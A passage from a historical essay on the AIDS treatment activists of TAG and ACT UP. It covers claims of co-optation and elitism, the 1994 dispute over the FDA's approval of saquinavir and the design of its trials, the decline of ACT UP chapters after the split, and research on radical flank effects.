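This would not obviously have been a bad thing. An activist who learns that small trials can mislead will start to sound like a researcher, and so will one whom researchers have talked out of a good objection. The best way to tell the two apart is to look at disputes in which researchers' interests differed from patients'. In 1992 and 1993 the institute directors wanted to keep control of their AIDS budgets, and TAG fought them and won, which is strong evidence that it had not simply joined their side.

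Activists and officials influenced each other. Schulman's book includes the remark, quoted in the London Review of Books, that Fauci "learned to use us, as well", for goals that were not necessarily in conflict with the activists' own. Someone can be useful to an official without being under his control. But the arrangement is safe only while their goals agree, and people outside the meetings cannot easily tell when that changes.

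### Elitism and capture

Kramer's complaint about TAG was different. He disagreed when Wolfe and others criticised T+D for meeting officials and companies, and recalled saying, "Of course, you go inside!" He had thought of ACT UP as good cops who negotiated and bad cops who frightened the other side into negotiating. At one meeting with Hoffmann-La Roche, the man next to him was shaking with fear.

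Kramer could not forgive T+D for breaking up the pair. He said that, as Wolfe had predicted, its members had become "drunk on hubris" because they could telephone a company's chief scientists and thought they no longer needed anyone fighting outside. He also called TAG "right-wing" in 1998. But he mainly described pride, which does not necessarily mean that they were working for the other side.

Much of the criticism of TAG is about elitism, meaning who took part, how they decided things and how they treated everyone else. TAG's leaders accepted some of this criticism. Barr wrote of "increasing elitism" after TAG hired staff, and Harrington applied the word "elitist" to treatment activism in general. Schulman, who says she never took a side in the split, faults T+D's members for "telegraphing a feeling of superiority and disrespect".

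Capture means that a critic has come to serve the interests of the body it is supposed to pressure. Elitism does not prove capture, because a few men from expensive universities can still attack a government agency, as TAG did. A group with open meetings can also end up repeating a company's claims, as Hogan accused ACT UP New York of doing over protease inhibitors.

But elitism does make capture harder to detect and to stop. If TAG had begun to go easy on its donors after 1997, no voting members could have objected. Harrington seemed to recognise the danger. He told Kurth he was proud that TAG had held its position, and added that "you have to watch yourself all the time". Such constant self-scrutiny would have been difficult for five people who relied on drug companies for half of their budget.

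### Whose gains count?

Officials and researchers had clearly accepted TAG. They returned its calls, and Harrington served on the panel that wrote the federal guidelines for HIV treatment. Gamson's table lists two possible outcomes for an accepted group, full response and co-optation, and which one applies to TAG depends on who gained.

For patients with a doctor and a way to pay, the outcome looks like a full response, because from 1996 they could get drug combinations that kept many of them alive. Judged at the end of 1994, however, TAG would have looked much closer to co-optation, because the same patients had a better-organised NIH but no drug that controlled the virus for long. The new drugs also owed little to the NIH reform, so TAG cannot take much of the credit for them.

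Patients without insurance, who had made up a third of ACT UP's own membership, did much less well. They were not shut out altogether, because the federal government had helped states buy HIV drugs for poor patients since 1987, starting with AZT. But Schulman told Cohen that for all the movement's victories, "the issue of access was not won". She pointed to Linda Villarosa's 2017 reporting that Black gay men in the American South had a higher rate of HIV infection than any other population in the world, more than 20 years after effective drugs arrived. Infection rates are only an indirect measure of access to treatment, but a relevant one, because people on effective treatment do not pass the virus on through sex. If we count only uninsured patients, the result is close to Gamson's definition of co-optation, because TAG won acceptance and the patients gained little.

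Gamson counted gains for the people a group acted for, so the result depends on whom TAG acted for. TAG aimed to improve research and did fairly well at that. ACT UP had promised to end the AIDS crisis, which affects everyone who has the disease. When Wolfe said that TAG had separated medicine from politics, she was in effect objecting to its narrower aim. She had a point, because TAG's focus on research did nothing for patients who could not afford the drugs.

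Wolfe's own campaign roughly fits a different category in the table, which Gamson called pre-emption, in which people gain something although their opponents never accept the group that demanded it. Schulman told Cohen that the women who fought over the definition of AIDS could not get a meeting for two years, and that officials never treated them as regular partners. After four years they still won a broader definition, which brought benefits to many women. By 2001, according to Schneps Media, all but one of the HIV-positive women in ACT UP had died.

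ACT UP did not win health insurance for everyone either, so the position of uninsured patients does not by itself show that TAG gave up their cause. Evidence that TAG had kept its seats by dropping the demand for universal insurance would be stronger. Smith, Carter and ACT UP Philadelphia described no such bargain, and TAG called for single-payer health care in the same 1992 report that asked Congress to take power away from Fauci.

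## Who stood closer to the drug companies in the 1994 saquinavir dispute?

In the summer of 1994 TAG asked the FDA to hold back a new AIDS drug, saquinavir, until there was better evidence about it. The manufacturer, Roche, wanted to start selling the drug as soon as it could. Many activists, including members of ACT UP and the San Francisco treatment group Project Inform, also wanted it to be available quickly. If TAG had been serving drug companies' interests instead of patients', we would expect it to have sided with Roche.

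TAG's stand is strong evidence against that charge, but the group was not necessarily right about the drug. TAG's opponents had good reasons for wanting saquinavir quickly, and Harrington later claimed more credit for the outcome than TAG had earned.

### Why TAG changed its mind about fast approval

TAG's founders had campaigned for accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug on surrogate-marker evidence if it later confirms the benefit. This worked well with ddI, which the FDA licensed in October 1991 because it slightly raised CD4 counts. David Kessler, then head of the FDA, recalled in *IOM 25th Anniversary Lecture* (1994) that by the following April the manufacturer had persuasive evidence that the drug helped patients.

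In *Ten Texts on Saquinavir*, Harrington (2001) describes representing patients on the FDA's advisory committee when it considered Roche's drug ddC in April 1992. He had seen no evidence that ddC was safe or effective, but after a long meeting with other activists, he voted to license it for use with AZT because most of them wanted it. According to Harrington, Roche never carried out the follow-up studies it had promised.

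In May 1994 the committee considered another drug, d4T, which the FDA went on to license. Gonsalves was on the panel and could not bring himself to vote for it. According to TAG, the puzzled chair asked an FDA official whether evidence was required or even allowed, and he said it was allowed but not required.

Harrington's former partner, Jay Funk, had died of AIDS early that year, and Harrington no longer felt like going along with the majority. Spencer Cox, TAG's specialist in antiviral drugs, said in TIME's *Let's Not Be Too Hasty* that activists had been naive about the FDA's rules and that "there are standards for a reason."

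### What ACTG 229 showed

Saquinavir was the first protease inhibitor to enter trials in patients. Roche's case for it rested mainly on ACTG 229, a 24-week trial in 302 people who had already taken AZT for at least four months and had CD4 counts between 50 and 300. Researchers randomly assigned them to one of three combinations.

| Result at 24 weeks | AZT, ddC and saquinavir | AZT and saquinavir | AZT and ddC |
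|---|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 95 | 98 | 100 |
| CD4 count up by 25 cells or 25% | 63% | 53% | 33% |
| Virus in blood cells down tenfold | 44% | 9% | 22% |
| Major clinical events | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Deaths | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The three-drug combination did best on the laboratory measures. Saquinavir with AZT did not clearly beat ddC with AZT, and ddC was a weak drug. The trial's investigators urged caution because some patients' CD4 counts had started to drift down after week 12.

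The dose was also too low. Only about 4 per cent of the drug reached the bloodstream, and Roche had not established how much patients could tolerate. Harrington had raised this in 1992, when he sat on the ACTG committee that reviewed the plan. Government reviewers shared his concern, and the trial's statistician warned that the study could not detect a moderate effect. At one meeting, Harrington recalls, two senior researchers went into the hallway with Roche's representative, looked over some papers, and came back and said the dose was fine.

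On that occasion, Harrington's seat fitted Selznick's idea of formal co-optation quite well. He could ask questions, but the researchers and the company made the decision. But the seat also gave him detailed knowledge of the trial's faults, which he used against Roche two years later.

### Why 100 patients per group were too few

Suppose that 20 per cent of patients on standard treatment develop AIDS or die during a trial, and that a new drug cuts this to 15 per cent. It would prevent a quarter of these outcomes, which any patient would want to know. The number of patients needed in each group, or "arm", is roughly:

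n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ (0.20 − 0.15)² ≈ 900

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, which is called its "power". The middle term measures how much results vary by chance. The last term is the square of the difference between the arms, so a drug with half the effect needs about four times as many patients.

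A trial with 100 patients per arm would be expected to see 20 bad outcomes on the old treatment and 15 on the new one. Luck alone often produces a gap of five. Such a trial would have only about a 15 per cent chance of detecting the benefit, and in roughly one trial in five the better drug would look no better than the old one. For a trial of this size to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the benefit, the drug would have to cut bad outcomes from 20 per cent to about 7.

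ACTG 229 was an even weaker test of whether patients stayed well, because it lasted less than six months and only 11 major clinical events occurred.

Many earlier trials had the same fault. Staley wrote in *Start Making Sense* (1995) that most trials after the first AZT study could detect a drug's advantage over AZT only if it was at least 50 per cent better. In *A Report to the FDA Antiviral Drugs Advisory Committee* (Cox, Davidson and colleagues, 1994), Gonsalves complained that researchers were looking for "home runs" and missing drugs with smaller benefits, which might add up to a large benefit if patients took the drugs together.

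### The letter and the 18,000-person trial

On 16 June 1994 eight activists, four of them signing for TAG, wrote to David Kessler at the FDA. Barr and Link, who had joined TAG when it began, signed for Gay Men's Health Crisis, a large New York AIDS charity, and the other two signed for AIDS groups in Baltimore and Washington. Treatment Action Group's *Letter to David Kessler, US FDA* (1994) urged him not to invite an application from Roche until the FDA, its advisers, the company and patients had discussed it further. The signers feared approval would set a low standard for every later protease inhibitor. They also thought researchers would then have to compare new drugs with saquinavir without knowing whether it worked.

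They proposed a large simple trial, which enrols many patients, collects little data on each and counts plain outcomes such as AIDS or death. Anyone with HIV and a CD4 count under 500 could join and keep taking whatever older drugs they chose. Researchers would add a placebo or one of two doses of saquinavir. A separate programme would give saquinavir to people with CD4 counts under 50 and to anyone for whom all the standard drugs had failed.

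TAG first estimated that the trial would need 18,000 people. That number looks less strange given that many of them would have been fairly healthy. If only 4 per cent of patients on standard treatment fell ill or died, a trial would need about 5,300 people per arm to detect a drug that prevented a quarter of those cases, or nearly 16,000 people across three arms.

TIME reported that the study would take two to five years, so it mattered a great deal whether patients would have to wait for its results. TAG was not clear enough about this at first. In their June letter, the signers offered the trial "instead of Accelerated Approval at the present time", and activists who read only that letter had good reason to fear a long delay. By September, TAG said it would accept accelerated approval once a trial likely to give a clear answer was well under way.

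Several of the signers put their case to Kessler in person on 11 July. According to Treatment Action Group (1994), Gonsalves showed him an analysis of 16 trials of the older drugs. A rise in CD4 count was associated with longer survival in only two of them.

### The fax war

Roche obtained the letter and, by Harrington's account, "furiously faxed it to scores of activist organizations". In August the financial weekly Barron's put the argument on its front page, with a headline asking whether there were too many drugs for AIDS. Cox had not said there were, but his picture ran with the article, and for a few weeks he was the most hated AIDS activist in the country.

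*TAG, ACT UP in Hot Fax War* (Thomas, 1994) describes the reaction. Martin Delaney of Project Inform circulated a statement defending accelerated approval. At a meeting of ACT UP New York in mid-August, people passed around an unsigned circular that called TAG's members a "genocidal, patriarchal elite". It soon spread across the country. Because it was unsigned, the circular is poor evidence of what ACT UP as a whole thought, but it does show how angry some people were.

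Cox said its authors were "either too dumb to discuss the issues" or making "a conscious political move". Staley wrote that self-empowered patients now sought "only to save themselves". Both remarks come close to impugning the motives of TAG's opponents, though Harrington later said he could not recall anyone in TAG doing so publicly.

### The case for not waiting

Delaney wanted the FDA to approve protease inhibitors as quickly as possible, even if nobody yet knew how well they worked. Jeff Getty of ACT UP Golden Gate told Thomas that he had expected to have one in his medicine cabinet by November.

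For some patients this was a matter of survival. In *Protease Inhibited*, Horn (1996) interviewed Steve Visscher, a New Yorker who had tried every available antiviral drug. In August 1995 he began taking saquinavir with two older drugs, through a Roche programme for patients who had run out of options. Within months the virus in his blood had fallen almost to zero and he had more energy. "I could be dead waiting for it," he said of the drugs that came later. A trial with results two years away would have been useless to him, however well designed.

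Approval also affected who could get a drug. Activists from the rural South told Kessler that the nearest doctor willing to prescribe experimental drugs was a day's journey away. Before the FDA licensed d4T, 85 per cent of the people who received it were white. TAG wanted companies to run programmes that supplied drugs before approval, but these mostly reached patients who already had good doctors.

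TAG replied that a licence did not do much for poor patients either. Gonsalves argued that doctors in public clinics were wary of drugs with known side effects and unknown benefits. Staley wrote that patients in Medicaid clinics in New York, Newark and Miami rarely got anything but AZT. Both sides were partly right, because a licence would make a drug available in local pharmacies, but doctors still had to believe it was worth prescribing.

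Other critics worried that the cost of stricter rules might drive small companies out of AIDS research. Some also told Kessler that large trials were not worth the trouble until better drugs existed, and that small trials would be enough to show the benefits of a really good drug. Staley answered that such a drug might not come soon, and that patients needed to make the best of modest ones.

### The September hearing

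The FDA's advisers met on 12 and 13 September 1994. More than 200 people attended and nearly 50 spoke, many of them against TAG. Horn reports that more than 50 organisations had united to defend accelerated approval.

But the two sides agreed about a good deal. BioWorld, a biotechnology newsletter, reported that TAG's board and ACT UP New York's T+D committee had complained in a joint statement that the makers of the two drugs with accelerated approval had not settled the open questions about those drugs, and that nobody could compel the companies to do so. The 1992 split also did not neatly determine who took which side in 1994. TAG's report for the hearing had six authors, including Rebecca Pringle Smith, who had relayed the women's complaints about Fauci in ACT UP.

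Kessler defended accelerated approval. On the second day, the advisers recommended that companies submit detailed plans for follow-up studies before applying for early approval, but they did not ask for an 18,000-person trial. Some advisers wanted the FDA to revoke a drug's licence if the company did not finish these studies within one to three years. Paul Meier, a statistician on the panel, doubted that the FDA would dare to withdraw a drug that patients believed in. Kessler told BioWorld's reporter and the panel that the agency had "the resolve to put the genie back into the bottle", but he preferred flexible deadlines.

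TAG had therefore lost the argument over its giant trial but made progress on follow-up studies. By early 1995 tempers had cooled enough for TAG, ACT UP's T+D and Project Inform to sign a joint petition asking Roche to give saquinavir to patients who could not wait for a licence. POZ called the petition a truce.

### What the larger trials found

Roche rejected the 18,000-person trial but changed its own plans, partly in response to TAG. It enlarged a trial in patients new to treatment from 1,800 people to about 3,300 and shrank a trial in patients who had already taken AZT from 1,200 to about 900.

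In February 1995 Harrington called the design of the smaller trial "exceedingly naive". Roche had planned it to detect a fall from 25 per cent to 12 in the share of patients getting worse, though the best earlier result in such patients was a relative improvement of only 15 per cent. Harrington expected the trial to settle little. But in May 1996 Roche announced that saquinavir with ddC had prolonged patients' lives in this trial. Harrington's forecast was wrong, although the trial probably exaggerated saquinavir's benefit by comparing the combination with ddC alone, which few doctors would have recommended.

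Abbott, another manufacturer, took more of TAG's advice. Cox helped design its trial of the protease inhibitor ritonavir, in which patients added ritonavir or a placebo to older drugs of their choice. The trial enrolled 1,090 people with advanced disease and CD4 counts of 100 or less. The Lancet published the final report in 1998. Patients were followed for a median of about 29 weeks before everyone was offered ritonavir. In that time, 22 per cent of those on ritonavir developed an AIDS-defining illness or died, compared with 37.5 per cent of those on the placebo. After about a year, 16 per cent of the ritonavir group and 23 per cent of the placebo group had died.

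This was TAG's best result. Because the trial counted illness and death, the FDA could give ritonavir full approval straight away, and doctors knew that it saved lives. But the trial had one sixteenth as many patients as TAG had proposed for saquinavir. That was enough because the patients were very ill and the drug was strong, much as the critics of giant trials had predicted.

The FDA announced on 7 December 1995 that it had approved saquinavir after a 97-day review (FDA, 1995). *Expanded Access and Expedited Approval*, a summary of the agency's decisions, dates the approvals of ritonavir and Merck's indinavir to March 1996. Indinavir got accelerated approval, the fast route that ACT UP and Project Inform had defended, on laboratory measures alone. The route worked well for that drug, since a later trial confirmed that indinavir prolonged health and life.

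### Did events vindicate TAG?

Harrington said in 1998 that TAG's intervention had "prevented an epidemic of cross-resistance". HIV that becomes resistant to one drug may also resist related drugs. Saquinavir's low dose made resistance more likely, and in one study half the patients on a saquinavir combination developed resistance within a year. He argued that if thousands of people had started saquinavir early, many would have benefited less from ritonavir and indinavir.

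His evidence was the trial ACTG 333, which enrolled patients who had already taken saquinavir for an average of 112 weeks. Researchers assigned them to stay on it, switch to a better-absorbed version, or switch to indinavir. An interim analysis covered the first 72 patients after eight weeks. Virus levels had fallen by about 74 per cent in the indinavir group but had not fallen in either saquinavir group. Falls of 99 per cent were common in people taking a strong protease inhibitor for the first time. The researchers stopped enrolling patients.

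The result makes it likely that early saquinavir made later treatment less effective for some people. But the trial had no comparison group taking a protease inhibitor for the first time, and the patients had to keep their older companion drugs for the first eight weeks, which may also have weakened the response. They had taken saquinavir for more than two years, whereas someone who started at the beginning of 1995 could have switched to a stronger drug after about 14 months, with less time to develop resistance.

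A bigger problem with Harrington's claim is that TAG probably did not cause the delay. Staley admitted that the letter "wasn't necessary", because the FDA had already told Roche that it was applying too early. The signers were worried about safety data, follow-up trials and surrogate markers, and the letter did not mention resistance. In 2001 Harrington himself called it "fortuitous" that saquinavir had not reached the market a year sooner.

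TAG also supported the drug at the same low dose in November 1995, though it asked for a prominent warning about cross-resistance. It was even willing to let patients who could not take other drugs use saquinavir alone, which the FDA's advisers refused to recommend.

The delay may have caused some deaths as well as preventing others. If the FDA had accepted an application in the summer of 1994, saquinavir might have gone on sale about a year earlier. Some people who died in 1995 could have lived longer, perhaps long enough to take ritonavir or indinavir. But people who survived until 1996 had a better chance of responding to those drugs if they had not taken saquinavir. The trials do not show how many people were in each group, so they cannot establish whether the delay did more good than harm.

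Roche could have helped the first group without a licence. The signers had asked for a programme for the sickest patients in June 1994, and by November a wide range of activists were asking for one. Roche did not open one until mid-1995, and then chose patients by lottery. Supplies were short and the drug was hard to make, but Roche bears more of the blame for this than TAG does.

TAG's general complaint about follow-up studies has held up better than its claim about resistance. *Strengthening the Accelerated Approval Pathway*, a 2021 review by ICER, an American institute that assesses the value of drugs, still listed "delayed and inadequate confirmatory studies" among the problems with accelerated approval.

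### Agreeing with a company is not capture

Opponents of TAG's plan were in what Thomas called the "unfamiliar position" of defending multinational drug companies. Carlton Hogan was harsher in his 1995 reply to Davids, writing that ACT UP New York and Project Inform had "rolled over big" and repeated almost everything that Ed Skolnick of Merck said about measuring the virus in patients' blood. Hogan was not neutral, since he had co-written TAG's report for the September hearing.

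The activists he mocked were also largely right about the science, so they may have repeated a company's claim because it was true. The FDA later accepted a fall in the amount of virus as grounds for accelerated approval, according to BioWorld. Doctors also came to rely on measuring the amount of virus to judge whether treatment was working.

ACT UP sided with Roche more than TAG did in 1994, but that did not prove the company had captured it. Getty and Visscher had an obvious reason to want saquinavir that had nothing to do with Roche's profits. Bill Bahlman, an ACT UP member on the FDA's advisory committee, thought in 1995 that patients could not wait for perfect evidence, but he also criticised Roche for testing saquinavir with only two of the five older drugs.

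TAG's position is more informative because it threatened to cost Roche money. TAG wanted the same standard for all protease inhibitors and also criticised the plans of Roche's rivals, Merck and Abbott, which suggests it was not holding Roche back to help them. Harrington found Merck the least receptive of the three companies. The dispute shows that in 1994 TAG would fight the industry over something that mattered a great deal to the companies, but it cannot show how TAG behaved later, when drug companies supplied half of its budget.

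TAG was closer to statisticians and officials than to drug companies. Thomas wrote that TAG had "the ear of the FDA", and Kessler opened his lecture that November with the story of TAG's visit. He also adopted TAG's framing of the problem as a balance between "access and answers". But TAG wanted the FDA to be stricter than Kessler did, and he did not change his position on accelerated approval.

The dispute most supports the complaint that TAG answered to nobody. Its members wrote to the FDA as "people with AIDS/HIV, advocates and physicians" about a drug that thousands of others were waiting for. Most of those others learned of the letter from Roche's faxes. Harrington conceded in 2001 that TAG had "made a mistake by not consulting more widely". He thought other activists might have understood TAG's aims if TAG itself had made the argument to them earlier.

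## Did the split weaken the two groups?

During the saquinavir dispute, TAG could no longer ask ACT UP's Monday meeting for support, and some of its opponents had once been arrested alongside its members. ACT UP had by then shrunk to a fraction of its old size. Schulman believes TAG's departure did lasting harm to ACT UP, while Harrington believes ACT UP's way of working had already run its course.

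### The health-care movement that never formed

Schulman counts only 12 people who left ACT UP. In *Sarah Schulman with Pac Pobric* (2021), an interview about her history of ACT UP, she called the split "terrible" and "rancorous". She said it demoralised people at a time when friends were dying and no new treatments were arriving. Pobric asked whether ACT UP might have grown into a movement for universal health care without the split, as Gregg Bordowitz had hoped, and Schulman called this "an active possibility".

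She is more cautious in her book. According to Schneps Media, she writes that "we don't know" whether ACT UP could have created or contributed to such a movement if it had healed.

The caution is justified. The people who left were specialists in drug research, while Maxine Wolfe and others who cared most about access to care stayed. AIDS was also killing the likeliest leaders of a health-care campaign. Schulman told Jeff Ordower, in *ACT UP Was a Vanguard Organization*, that early members such as Vito Russo and Marty Robinson were "old lefties" who wanted universal care, and that a slightly more conservative group took their place because "the first group literally died". In 1994 President Clinton's plan for near-universal insurance failed in Congress, although he had far more power than any protest group. A united ACT UP would have argued more loudly for universal care, but it is hard to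 see how it would have changed that result.

Schulman is more convincing about morale. Other people had left ACT UP without wrecking it. Its housing committee had already become Housing Works, a separate organisation that provides homes and services to people with AIDS. ACT UP did not allow its committees to run social services, so everyone understood why the housing activists had to leave. But T+D's members left after a year of personal attacks, and their departure looked like a judgement on the people who stayed.

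Some of those people also felt used. Schulman told Ordower that nobody had ever explained the inside/outside strategy at a meeting. Years later, she learned from David Barr that he had helped plan the 1988 FDA protest partly to get officials to take his calls. She thought the strategy was "for the best", but also that things might have ended differently if everyone had known about it.

### Attendance, money and chapters

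Schulman says that Monday meetings in the good years drew 300 to 700 people, and never more. Smith reported in the spring of 1993 that meetings which had once attracted "thousands" now drew about 100. "Thousands" is almost certainly too high, since ACT UP's largest demonstration drew only 7,000. Smith's figure of about 100 deserves more trust because she was describing meetings at the time. Together, the two accounts suggest that attendance fell by at least two thirds.

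Schulman's range covers several years rather than the weeks before January 1992, so we cannot tell from it when the fall began. Smith did not blame the split either. She thought ACT UP had worn itself out by failing to form alliances with people of colour, many of whom had left after disagreements about organising.

Former members interviewed two decades later most often said they had left because they were ready to move on with their studies, careers or private lives. The group's splintering was the second most common reason they gave, ahead of exhaustion. Most of those interviewed had left by the end of 1992.

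There is less evidence about money. ACT UP once raised $650,000 from an art auction, by Schulman's account, and it never applied for grants. TAG's first two large grants, in the spring of 1993, came to less than a fifth of that: $100,000 from Red, Hot & Blue, an AIDS fundraising project, and $25,000 from a family foundation, according to Harrington's *Once We Were Warriors*. But TAG's budget grew to half a million dollars by 1998, while the surviving ACT UP chapters were "small and underfunded", according to a POZ article by ACT UP's defenders.

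Estimates of the number of ACT UP chapters vary widely. POZ lists chapters in 54 cities in the United States and Puerto Rico, plus ten chapters abroad, at the movement's height in 1991. Schulman says there were 148 "in the end", which may include every chapter that ever existed. If POZ is right about the date, the movement as a whole peaked before TAG left.

### Los Angeles and Chicago

ACT UP's Los Angeles and Chicago chapters kept their treatment activists but lasted no better than the New York chapter, which suggests that losing those activists was not what ruined ACT UP New York.

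ACT UP's Los Angeles chapter shrank even though its treatment committee never broke away, according to *Anti-AIDS Activism in the 1980s and 1990s* by Benita Roth, a former member. Activists founded the chapter in December 1987. From early 1989 to the middle of 1992, 80 to 100 people regularly came to its weekly meetings, and sometimes twice as many. The chapter then dwindled for five years, and in 1997 its last three members voted to close it.

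Roth, a sociologist, looks for the causes of decline in ACT UP's Los Angeles chapter. The chapter's main opponent was the county government, which ran the public hospitals that poorer patients depended on. Activists won an AIDS ward and a clinic, but monitoring both wore them out. Important leaders died. National protests, which had once brought the chapter new energy, became harder to organise with other cities. A needle-exchange programme divided members far more than drug research did, because some doubted that a protest group should provide a service.

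The Los Angeles chapter also does not fit the usual account, in which white men wanted AIDS drugs and everyone else wanted health care. Mark Kostopoulos, a founder of the chapter who had HIV, consistently argued for universal care, and some of the chapter's women did not want to work on women's issues.

Roth dates TAG's departure to June 1992, five months later than TAG does. By her date, ACT UP's Los Angeles chapter began to decline at about the time the New York chapter split, but by TAG's date, the Los Angeles chapter stayed near its peak for months after the split. Roth does not argue that either event caused the other, and she objects to treating the New York chapter's history as that of every chapter.

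Deborah Gould, another sociologist and a former member of the Chicago chapter, said in the Windy City Times' *Talking to Debbie Gould about the demise of ACT UP Chicago* (2001) that the chapter had never really split. One man left in 1990 to start his own group, and another founded a chapter only for people with HIV, which she believed had rejoined the original after he died. Almost nobody left with either man.

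Chicago nevertheless closed after a final meeting in January 1995. Gould recalled that after Clinton's election in November 1992, people felt they no longer needed to be in the streets because "we have a friend in the White House". By late 1994 only the committee on prisons was still working. At the final meeting, the treasurer pointed out that hardly any post was arriving, so members voted to give up the post office box. They also voted to cancel the voicemail and close the bank account, which was losing money to monthly charges. Two newcomers had come that night hoping to get involved, and Gould remembered the old members "laughing and crying at the same time".

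ACT UP New York would therefore probably have shrunk even if T+D had stayed. The comparison cannot rule out that the split made the decline faster or steeper, since New York was several times the size of Los Angeles and had more to lose. But New York also outlasted both other chapters, and it still advertises a Monday meeting.

ACT UP began to decline before effective drugs arrived in 1996, although many people assume the drugs caused the decline. New York's meetings had dwindled by early 1993, and the Chicago chapter had closed a year before the new drug combinations came into wide use. The drugs' success may have ended some other chapters.

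### Despair

Chicago had no walkout, but it had the same quarrels that led to the one in New York. Gould, in *ACT UP, Racism, and the Question of How To Use History* (2012), traces these quarrels partly to fear. By the early 1990s the epidemic was still growing, and many activists had begun to doubt that protest could stop it. They came to think of the group's time and energy as scarce, so work on behalf of prisoners or on women's illnesses seemed to take time away from men who expected to be dead within two years.

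Tim Miller, a Chicago member, told Gould that the men who objected to such campaigns were not trying to be "anti-woman, or anti-black". They felt that "the clocks were ticking", and for many this was true. Gould does not think their fear excuses them. She argues that white middle-class men could treat new drugs as the whole fight against AIDS because they already had doctors and homes. Barr, one of these men, told her much the same. He thought somebody needed to calm people's fear that ACT UP would abandon them, but "that process didn't happen".

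People were just as frightened in 1988, when ACT UP was growing, but they had more hope then, so fear alone cannot explain its later decline. According to *Moving Politics*, a review in the Stanford Social Innovation Review of Gould's book on the movement, Gould traces the despair to the failure of one drug after another. That would have hurt any AIDS group, and it did hurt TAG. Researchers reported bad results for AZT, ddI and ddC at the international AIDS conference in June 1993, which Harrington called the most depressing ever. Chris DeBlasio, a founding member of TAG, died the following month.

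TAG survived these losses better than ACT UP did, probably because its work required so few people. A dozen experts could still write a report, even if they were discouraged, whereas ACT UP needed far more people than that for a protest like surrounding the FDA.

### Had protest stopped working?

Harrington gave a less sympathetic explanation in his London speech. He said drug companies and the press had become bored with demonstrations, which had turned into a "Dog Bites Man" story. "ACT UP had its time and served a valuable purpose," he concluded, but activists now needed "new formations".

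ACT UP's later record supports only part of this. Members kept protesting in New York, and some of their protests drew attention. According to the ACT UP Oral History Project, ACT UP began a series of joint protests in March 1994 to save the city's Division of AIDS Services, which helped patients get benefits and housing. In October 1996 about 1,000 people marched to the White House in a political funeral, a protest in which mourners carry the remains of people who died of AIDS. They threw ashes over the fence, and the New York Times printed a photograph.

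ACT UP's defenders in POZ listed some more practical successes, all from about the same time. Stadtlanders, a pharmacy company, cut its price for the protease inhibitor indinavir by 20 per cent the day after ACT UP members covered one of its shops with posters. This was the retailer's price, not the manufacturer's. Four AIDS organisations in Los Angeles withdrew their support for mandatory testing of pregnant women after activists flooded them with faxes. ACT UP Paris stopped production at an Abbott factory for six hours, and ritonavir became available in France afterwards. These are ACT UP's own claims, and the article offers no evidence about what Stadtlanders or Abbott would have done without the protests.

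Protests also worked in places where they were still new. POZ records that a hospital in Atlanta enlarged its AIDS clinic after activists set up a mock clinic on its lawn in 1993. In California, a long campaign over the treatment of women prisoners with AIDS led to better care.

ACT UP's most consequential later campaign was for access to the new drugs in poor countries, where almost nobody could afford them. In June 1999 members of the Philadelphia and New York chapters interrupted Vice-President Al Gore as he launched his presidential campaign, to protest against American pressure on South Africa to change a law meant to make medicines cheaper. The two governments settled the dispute in September. The following May, President Clinton ordered officials not to oppose such laws in sub-Saharan Africa as long as they complied with world trade rules. South African activists and aid organisations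 had been pressing for the same thing, so ACT UP cannot take all the credit. But a small number of its members had made an obscure trade dispute embarrassing for a presidential candidate.

Harrington was right that the old targets had grown used to protest, but he was wrong to conclude that it no longer worked, because Gore and a chain of pharmacies were not used to it.

What happened to ACT UP Golden Gate, San Francisco's breakaway treatment chapter, fits Harrington's view better. POZ's *Final Chapters* found that the group had renamed itself Survive AIDS and become a "buttoned-down" treatment group whose members had not been "'acting up' for quite some time". Specialising in treatment seems to have drawn activists away from protest even where they had meant to continue it.

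### Did TAG lose its leverage?

Staley credited demonstrations with getting activists into meetings. If officials still needed that pressure after 1992, TAG should have lost influence once it could no longer threaten a protest of any size. Harrington thought the pressure was no longer necessary. He asked Kurth why anyone would hold a demonstration when a phone call would do, referring to Washington after Clinton's election, when the people in charge of research had "let us in".

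TAG's success with the NIH reform in 1993 supports Harrington's position. Staley's own account of tactics is consistent with this. He told MEAction that an activist who gets nowhere with an official can go to the official's boss without holding a demonstration. TAG did roughly this when it took its dispute with the institute directors to Congress.

But ACT UP's reputation was still fresh in 1993, and an official who took TAG's calls could not rule out a protest outside. TAG's members could also still be rude. At the conference in June 1993, Derek Link stood up in a huge lecture hall and asked a researcher presenting results on a Roche drug, "How much is Roche paying you to say this?"

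TAG's later defeats are harder to reconcile with Harrington's confidence. It failed to get the giant saquinavir trial it wanted in 1994, and it could not stop a House committee from cutting the Office of AIDS Research's separate budget line in 1995. A larger group might have helped defend the budget line. TAG's former allies in ACT UP were among those who opposed the trial. In the split, TAG had lost a reserve of protesters and also the Monday meeting, where its members could have tested the idea for the trial on people who disagreed with them.

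Harrington may have felt the gap himself. Shortly before his London speech, he telephoned Larry Kramer for what he called a peace talk, after several years of silence. They discussed whether the epidemic had reached a turning point and what to do about it. "But where are the soldiers?" Kramer asked. Harrington answered in the speech that activists are not soldiers whom somebody can simply direct, which is true and also explains why TAG could not bring them back.

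### Radical flank effects

Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for a militant group's effect on the standing of a moderate group in the same movement. The effect is positive if the militants make the moderates look reasonable or make officials more eager to deal with them, and negative if the militants discredit the whole movement.

Herbert Haines tested the idea on the American civil rights movement in *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984). He tracked outside funding for seven organisations between 1957 and 1970. As riots spread and younger activists took up the slogan "Black Power" in the later 1960s, donations to moderate groups such as the National Urban League rose sharply, while the militant Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee lost much of its outside support. Haines concluded that foundations, companies and the government had turned to the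 moderates partly because the militants alarmed them.

TAG's finances followed a similar pattern, but the resemblance proves little. Haines studied one movement in a period when much else was changing, so the riots may not have caused the rise in donations that followed them. Money is also a poor measure of success. Donors who fund moderates to isolate militants may expect the moderates to stay moderate, which is one way co-optation happens.

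To get closer to cause and effect, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg ran two online experiments for *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). One was about animal rights and the other about climate change, with 2,772 participants in all. In each experiment, everyone read the same description of a moderate group. They also read about a second group in the same movement, and the researchers varied whether it had radical aims and whether it used radical tactics, such as destroying property.

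Participants supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics. Radical aims did not have this effect. The moderate group seemed less extreme in comparison with a group that used radical tactics, so participants identified with it more.

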